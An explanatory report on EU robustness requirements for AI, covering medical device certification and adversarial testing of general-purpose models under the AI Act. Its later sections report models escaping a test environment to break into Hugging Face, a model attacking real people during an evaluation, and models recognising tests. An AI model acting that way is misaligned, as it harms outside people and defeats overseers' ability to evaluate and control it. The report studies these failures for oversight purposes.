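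Audits also differ in what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, and "outside-the-box" access adds code, data, documentation and internal test results. TÜV AUSTRIA's audits depend heavily on outside-the-box access, since an auditor who saw only outputs could not find out that the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

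Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. Practitioners agree that the requirements seem sensible, but an auditor who follows them might still miss a fragile system. Researchers could test this by giving auditors several systems with known faults, such as a leaked test set or a missing drift monitor, and counting how many faults they find with and without the requirements.

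## Medical devices: what notified bodies accept as evidence

TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme is voluntary, but makers of diagnostic software usually need outside assessment. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 requires a notified body to approve all but the least risky products before they go on sale. Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply to these products until August 2028, but notified bodies have already approved many machine learning systems.

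### From risk class to CE mark

The manufacturer first states the device's intended purpose, including the patients, the users and the decision it supports. This purpose determines the risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most software in these three classes needs a notified body, while most class I software does not.

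The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with the design, the risk analysis, the test results and the instructions for use. The file also contains a clinical evaluation, which for software must show that the output corresponds to a real medical condition, that the software computes it correctly from the input, and that using the software on the intended patients achieves the intended clinical result. The data can come from published studies, tests on stored images or a new study with patients.

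The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management and reviews the technical file. For most class IIb products, it may review representative files from a group of similar devices instead of every file. It then issues a certificate valid for up to five years and audits the company at least once a year. The manufacturer must monitor the device in use, report serious incidents and, for class IIb, update a safety report every year.

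The file a manufacturer submits to a notified body contains measured accuracy on patient data, a risk analysis with a countermeasure for each foreseeable failure, and a plan for detecting problems after the device is sold. No step requires a formal proof of robustness. This is partly because nobody has a formula for what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so a proof tool could at most establish local robustness around particular images.

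### What the notified bodies ask

Europe's notified bodies have published a shared list of about 190 questions, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), which their European association wrote with its German counterpart. None of the questions uses the word "robustness", but many are about it:

| Kind of change | What the questionnaire asks the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable inputs | What are the risks if an input has the wrong format or someone produced it incorrectly, and how will the system behave? |
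| Other patients | What are the risks in a different population, and why should clinical data from one group apply to another? |
| Other surroundings | What are the risks in a different environment or on a different computing platform? |
| Extreme conditions | How did you determine the limits of safe operation, for example by a worst-case analysis? |
| Attacks | Have you hardened the algorithm against adversarial attacks? |
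| Change over time | How will you detect drift, and at what threshold will you act? |

One question in the questionnaire comes close to formal verification. Manufacturers are asked whether they consider evaluating how far individual features in tabular data, such as blood values, would have to change to alter the prediction. This distance resembles the maximal safe radius that Kwiatkowska and Zhang define, and proof tools could calculate it for a small network. But manufacturers only have to "consider" the evaluation, and the questionnaire doesn't specify how large the distance should be.

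Team-NB cites a supporting law or standard for most questions in its questionnaire, but not for the one on the limits of safe operation. An assessor who finds the answer to that question weak therefore has little to cite when objecting. The questionnaire is also voluntary, and its requirements apply to the manufacturer's processes, whereas the Commission wants harmonised standards under the AI Act to apply to the product.

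Notified bodies are stricter about systems that continue learning after they are sold, and do not currently consider them "certifiable" unless the manufacturer keeps them within the range it has validated. A manufacturer can retrain a model and release it as an update, but a significant change requires a new assessment.

### What the 2025 guidance adds

The questionnaire does not yet cover the AI Act's specific requirements, which are left for a later revision. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025) explains how the two laws apply together. The MDCG, a group of national experts who advise on the device rules, worked on the guidance with the AI Board, its equivalent for the AI Act. The guidance is a set of questions and answers and is not legally binding.

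According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR. The manufacturer can keep one quality management system and one technical file if they fully cover both laws. The notified body carries out one integrated assessment.

The manufacturer will have to add evidence of robustness under Article 15 to a file that already contains a clinical evaluation. Good clinical results alone will not be enough, because Article 15 also covers faults and attacks that may never have occurred in a clinical study. The guidance sets no threshold for robustness.

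BSI, a British standards and certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, lists robustness, bias and drift among the aspects of model performance to examine under the combined medical device and AI Act rules (BSI, 2025). The AI Act allows a notified body to run its own tests, but to test an X-ray classifier it would need correctly labelled images from hospitals whose data the manufacturer had not used.

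### ChestLink and its evidence

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb certificate for ChestLink in March 2022. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, ChestLink was the first approved imaging system to make diagnoses autonomously. If ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the final report without a radiologist. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

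Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* argues that "partial autonomy" would be a better description, since the system never reports a disease by itself. This restriction also makes the product easier to defend. ChestLink has a fallback, like the drone network that hands difficult situations to a lookup table. Engineers proved where the drone network agrees with its table, but ChestLink relies on its own confidence, which could be misplaced on an unfamiliar kind of image.

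Before certification, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at several pilot sites, where radiologists checked its reports. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* gives the company's results as 99% sensitivity, meaning the share of abnormal X-rays that the system does not clear as normal, and no clinically relevant errors. If 100,000 of the X-rays were abnormal, the system would have wrongly cleared about 1,000 of them, and someone must have judged all of those errors to be harmless. The claim of no clinically relevant errors therefore depends heavily on who made that judgement and how.

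Oxipit also introduces the system gradually. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes an audit of the hospital's old images, followed by a period in which Oxipit's staff and local radiologists check the reports. ChestLink works autonomously only after both steps. These steps are probably the arrangement's best protection against distribution shift, because they test the system on the hospital's own scanners and patients.

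Two later studies allow a comparison between settings. In Finland, Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on X-rays from primary care in Oulu. Oxipit (2022) announced that ChestLink had missed no critical findings in 10,000 X-rays. Plesner and colleagues (2023) studied 1,529 patients at Herlev and Gentofte Hospital and three other hospitals in the Copenhagen region, in a paper published in *Radiology* and reported by AuntMinnie.

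| | Finland, primary care | Denmark, hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed after exclusions | 9,579 | 1,529 |
| Share that were abnormal | 52% | 72% |
| Abnormal X-rays that ChestLink did not clear | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Normal X-rays that it cleared | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| Share of all X-rays correctly reported without a radiologist | 17.7% | 7.8% |
| Wrong reports among those it would have issued | 9 of 1,701 | 10 of 130 |

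The sensitivities look almost the same, but a "normal" report was wrong about one time in 200 in Finland and one time in 13 in Denmark. One reason is that the Danish hospitals had sicker patients. The studies also defined "abnormal" differently, since the Finnish researchers counted only significant findings. The comparison therefore does not prove that the software worked worse in Denmark, but a hospital can't assume that figures from elsewhere will apply to its own reports.

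The benefit also varied. *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022) gives the company's estimate that the system would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution. The Danish result was about half the low end of that range.

Most of the errors seem to have been minor. The nine in Finland included slightly enlarged hearts and a small amount of fluid around a lung. In Denmark, ChestLink cleared one of 617 X-rays with critical findings. Given the sample size, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.8%. The radiologists' original reports had identified 93.5% of the critical cases and 72.3% of all abnormal ones. ChestLink did better mainly because it would have passed more than nine in ten X-rays to a radiologist.

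Neither study tested altered images or attacks, and the public can't see what the notified body examined. As evidence of approval, Oxipit at first published its quality management certificate instead of the correct document, its declaration of conformity. Hardian Health later saw the declaration and found it correct, but such declarations name the product and the rules it meets and don't contain test results.

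### A trial with 106,000 women

Evidence from use can be much stronger than this. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial tested AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

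The researchers counted the cancers found at screening and the "interval cancers" that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which the screening had presumably missed:

    sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)
    with AI:      338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
    without AI:   262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The rate of false alarms was no higher with AI. But the gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

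A trial like this avoids several problems of laboratory tests. The mammograms came from real machines and included whatever noise, poor positioning and unusual anatomy occurred during the trial. Random assignment made the two groups comparable. The trial also measured how the radiologists and the software performed together, which is what matters to patients.

A trial gives limited information about robustness. The result is an average, so a serious weakness on one rare type of image may not show up in it. Radiologists in the trial may also have corrected mistakes by the software that less experienced ones elsewhere might miss. The Swedish trial took place in one region with one make of mammography machine and one AI product, so it could not show how the software would perform on other machines or in other populations.

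Software updates are another difficulty. The women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the full results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. A manufacturer may well have replaced its model by then. Repeating a trial of this size for every update is impractical, so the notified body has to decide whether tests on stored images are enough to show that the old result still holds for the new version.

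### When the hospital or the scanner changes

A British study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries and colleagues, 2023), shows that equipment can have a large effect. It tested a different commercial product on data from a regional screening programme. At the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, the software would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, while the programme actually recalled 5.0%. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced the software's recall rate to 13.0%.

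An update to the software of the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, although nobody had changed the AI. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the product would have recalled 91.4% of the women whose cancers the radiologists had found, so it could still recognise cancer. A manufacturer's plan for controlling changes to its own model would not have prevented this failure, but monitoring the recall rate would have revealed it within days.

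More recent work suggests why a model can depend so much on where an image comes from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten large models that developers build on to analyse tissue slides. They compared how strongly each model grouped images by biology, such as the type of cancer, with how strongly it grouped them by hospital. On their index, a score above 1 means that biology matters more than the hospital. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly.

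A slide's hospital was easier to predict from the models' internal representations than its cancer type. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same hospital. Staining methods and scanners differ between hospitals, and the models had picked up those differences. These are research models, not certified devices, and the index cannot be converted directly into a number of wrong diagnoses. But a manufacturer that builds a product on one of them could get excellent results at the hospitals in its training data and much worse results elsewhere.

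Many approved products have little published evidence. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 173 CE-marked radiology products in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. They found peer-reviewed evidence for 66%, up from 36% in a similar 2020 review. Of the published studies, 41% used data from more than one centre and 45% were independent of the vendor. The technical files may contain more evidence, but hospitals usually can't read them.

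A notified body could reasonably require results from several hospitals that contributed no training data, reported separately for each hospital and type of scanner. The questionnaire already asks for results broken down by features of the data, but it does not require a breakdown by hospital or scanner.

### Two laws or one

Legislators are still arguing about whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. Industry associations wanted the MDR to be the only route, and the European Parliament proposed moving devices to Section B of Annex I, which already covers aircraft and trains. The final compromise on the Digital Omnibus kept them in Section A, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

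A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025), could reverse that decision. It would revise the device laws and amend Annex I. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the bill would move medical devices to Section B, and the Commission would have to use implementing acts to add AI requirements for them to the device rules.

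The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the position largely keeps the Commission's proposal. National ministers agreed on their own version on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The Parliament and the ministers still have to agree on a common text, so the devices remain in Section A for now.

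TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, warned after the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It made a similar criticism of the ministers' position. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from such checks, though the warning may still be right.

Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, argues that the choice between Sections A and B does not affect what developers must do, because in Section B the same requirements would become part of the device laws. That is true only if the Commission copies the requirements faithfully and on time. If the implementing acts came late, a maker of X-ray software would have to meet the MDR's general demands for reliability and performance but no explicit requirement on adversarial attacks.

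### Too few assessors

Whichever law applies, notified bodies have to review the files. Austria's public health institute, GÖG (2025), surveyed all 53 notified bodies that member states had designated for medical devices and laboratory tests. These bodies may need a further designation under the AI Act. The association Team-NB expected in 2026 that the designation procedures might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the devices before August 2028, and Team-NB predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline.

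No cited standard covers robustness, so the assessor has to judge for each device whether the manufacturer tested it across enough hospitals, scanners and patient groups. This adds to the workload, and few people understand both radiology and machine learning well enough to make that judgment.

The Commission has also drafted a regulation that, according to Reed Smith, would harmonise notified bodies' timelines and their rules on quotations and costs. Manufacturers would get more predictable reviews, but a fixed deadline could leave an assessor less time to question a weak test.

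## General-purpose models: adversarial testing under the Code of Practice

A notified body that reviews chest X-ray software knows the software's purpose and intended patients. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can't specify a purpose or a group of users, because customers use the same model for thousands of things. The AI Act has separate rules for these models. Developers of the most advanced ones must test them and report the results, but no outside body approves a model before it goes on sale.

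### Why the earlier methods do not carry over

A robustness test needs a definition of correct behaviour. The traffic sign classifier has to name the sign, but a language model may have to translate a contract, write a program or answer a question about medicine. Correct behaviour also depends on the context, since a frank list of a drug's side effects is appropriate in an answer to a doctor but not in a bedtime story.

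General-purpose models also have no operational design domain, since users can type anything. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token prompts, the same as the number of input combinations in the exhaustive check of a collision avoidance network. Checking every three-token prompt at a million runs per second would take about 32 years.

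Proof tools also need a region of similar inputs. For images, a limit on how much each pixel can change defines this region. In text, changing one letter can turn "the patient is now allergic" into "the patient is not allergic", while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical description of tokens and changes in meaning.

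Size is also an obstacle. The same work reports that SMT solvers (the family of tools that includes Reluplex) and abstract interpretation still apply only to small networks. Language models use the transformer design, and the winner of the 2026 verification contest had trouble with transformers even in tiny image networks.

### What researchers have certified

Researchers use "certified" for several kinds of result, so there is no single record for the largest certified language model. One kind is a proof about the network itself. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* treats such proofs, for individual properties of models with billions of parameters, as a future possibility.

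Researchers have certified larger models by proving a property of a procedure built around the model. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues did this with a filter that detects harmful requests. They proved that if the filter recognises a request as harmful, the procedure will still reject it after someone adds no more than a set number of tokens to the end. One version of the filter was Llama 2, a language model whose smallest release has 7 billion parameters.

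Suppose an attacker can add at most 20 tokens to the end of a request. The procedure runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the request if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so the guarantee holds for a filter of any size and nobody has to analyse the network.

The guarantee does not cover rewording, or harmful requests that the filter misses even without extra tokens. If the 20 extra tokens could be scattered anywhere in a text of 120 tokens, the procedure would have to check more than 10²² versions. The procedure can also reject harmless requests. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" looks more harmful without its last two tokens.

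Statistical certificates are a weaker alternative. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that a model's performance holds on altered versions of a prompt, up to a failure ratio of 0.1. The method relies on the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. In simplified form, if the margin has mean m and standard deviation s across random alterations, Chebyshev's inequality gives:

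    share of altered prompts with a wrong answer ≤ s² / m²

With a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the limit is 0.36/4 = 0.09, and the prompt passes. Without further training, the models qualified for such certificates only for certain tasks and to a limited extent, but training them to reduce the bias that the alterations caused helped considerably. The certificate covers random alterations but not attacks.

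A failure ratio of 0.1 is also far too high for dangerous answers. If a model gives a billion answers a day and one in 10 million is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. A tester would need about 30 million random tests without a failure to rule out a higher rate. Rare-event methods such as multi-level splitting need fewer tests, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls adapting them to language models an open challenge and proposes its own method.

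### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. It must also assess and mitigate those risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

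Adversarial testing under the Code of Practice has a narrower aim than robustness in Article 15. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that providers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A model whose answer to a tax question changes because of a typing error poses none of these risks, so it could meet Article 55 and still be too fragile for a tax adviser to use.

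The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each provider writes a framework for managing systemic risk. The provider defines tiers for each risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It then evaluates the model with methods such as question sets, practical tasks and adversarial testing.

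Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one the provider has already assessed or the provider has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The provider sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, by the time of release. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

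The chapter also separates four responsibilities within the provider's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The manager who owns a risk should therefore not be the only person vouching that it is under control.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Providers that do not sign still have the same duties. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

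### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can order a provider to reduce risks, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can be as high as those for breaching Article 15, and apply to misleading answers and refused access as well as breaches of the main duties. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

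Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received them, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

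Most of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic has come from incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In November, the Commission asked both how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

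It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", a requirement that would have little effect if the Act excluded everything that happens in a laboratory. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped.

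The office also has few people for this work. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is about one for each provider that received a request. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, say that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

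### No certificate and no pass mark

A provider that follows the Code doesn't get a certificate like the one a maker of diagnostic software gets after satisfying a notified body. The provider decides for itself that the risk is acceptable, releases the model and sends in its report, and the Commission can disagree later. Most recruitment and credit scoring systems will also go on sale without an outside check, but their providers will have to declare conformity with Article 15 and may eventually have a harmonised standard to follow.

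The Code sets no score that a model must reach. Developers publish a report with a model, called a system card. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still released the model. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic both made the estimate and decided that "low" was acceptable. An outside assessor could check the reasoning, but the Code sets no limit to compare the estimate with.

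There are good reasons not to write a pass mark into the Code. Nobody knows which test score corresponds to an acceptable risk of, say, a major cyberattack, and developers would soon train their models to pass any fixed public test. A pass mark could also be out of date within months, because new attacks appear faster than defences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* counts more than 400 papers on attacks on language models between 2023 and 2025 and more than 200 on defences. But these reasons do not explain why the company that earns money from the model should choose the limits. The AI Office could approve each provider's limits before testing begins, without changing the Code.

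### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that engineers had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce emissions only during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include many descriptions of tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

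Statistical testing assumes that test cases resemble real use in every way that affects the result. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, a tester can normally say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and this could have changed its behaviour, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. At the same confidence level, the true rate could then be as high as 7.2%. Even that is optimistic, because Anthropic found with the earlier Mythos 5 that models do not always state such suspicions, so some of the 40 may be affected too.

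A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so the 96% figure does not show how often the model's behaviour changed. If the model behaves equally well either way, the suspicion is harmless. Anthropic has tried to measure the link between test awareness and behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

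A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse, as it did during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

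Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to have treated the situation as a simulation. A good result deserves less weight, as does an unsuccessful search for adversarial examples. A provider can support a good result with evidence from actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. However, UK AISI warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

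### Companies that build on another firm's model

Suppose a small company sells software that scores job applications with a language model accessed through the developer's programming interface (API). From December 2027 the software will be a high-risk system. Article 15 makes the company responsible for the software's robustness, although the company can't see the model's parameters or training data.

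A recruitment product has a fixed task, which helps the company because it can limit the product's domain to, for example, German and English applications for office jobs. It could require that an applicant's score on a ten-point scale change by no more than one point when the layout, the date format or the order of sections changes. If none of 299 real applications, drawn at random, violates this requirement after such changes, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Because a language model can give different answers to the same text, the company should also measure how much scores vary when the application stays the same.

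| Evidence | Can the company produce it through an API? |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on a random sample of its own cases | Yes |
| Adversarial testing of the finished product | Yes, as far as the developer's terms allow |
| Proof about the network | No, since it lacks the parameters |
| Assurance that public test questions were not in the training data | No, it depends on the developer's disclosure |
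| Assurance that the tested model is still the one in use | Only if the developer keeps versions fixed |

The developer's own tests fill few of these gaps. Under Article 53, developers must give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. The Transparency chapter of Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides a form for this. But the Act directs the detailed results of evaluations and adversarial testing to the authorities and does not require developers to share them with customers. Published system cards help only partly. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test methods or on configurations unavailable through public APIs, so the setup a customer buys may behave differently from the one tested.

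Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. A large bank could probably negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes, but a company with ten employees will usually have to accept standard terms. If the model's developer neglects its duties, the company can complain to the AI Office through a new channel for such customers. It could obtain missing documentation this way, but not a robustness test on job applications.

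An open-weight model, which the company can download and run itself, would solve the version problem. It would also give an assessor access to the parameters, but proof tools can't yet handle networks of that size.

Otherwise, the company depends on the model staying available. Cornelißen advises businesses to plan for the Commission restricting a model in the EU and to design their software so that they can switch to another. In ordinary software, switching may just mean changing a setting. But for the recruitment system, the 299 results would apply only to the old model, so the company would have to repeat the tests before relying on the new one.
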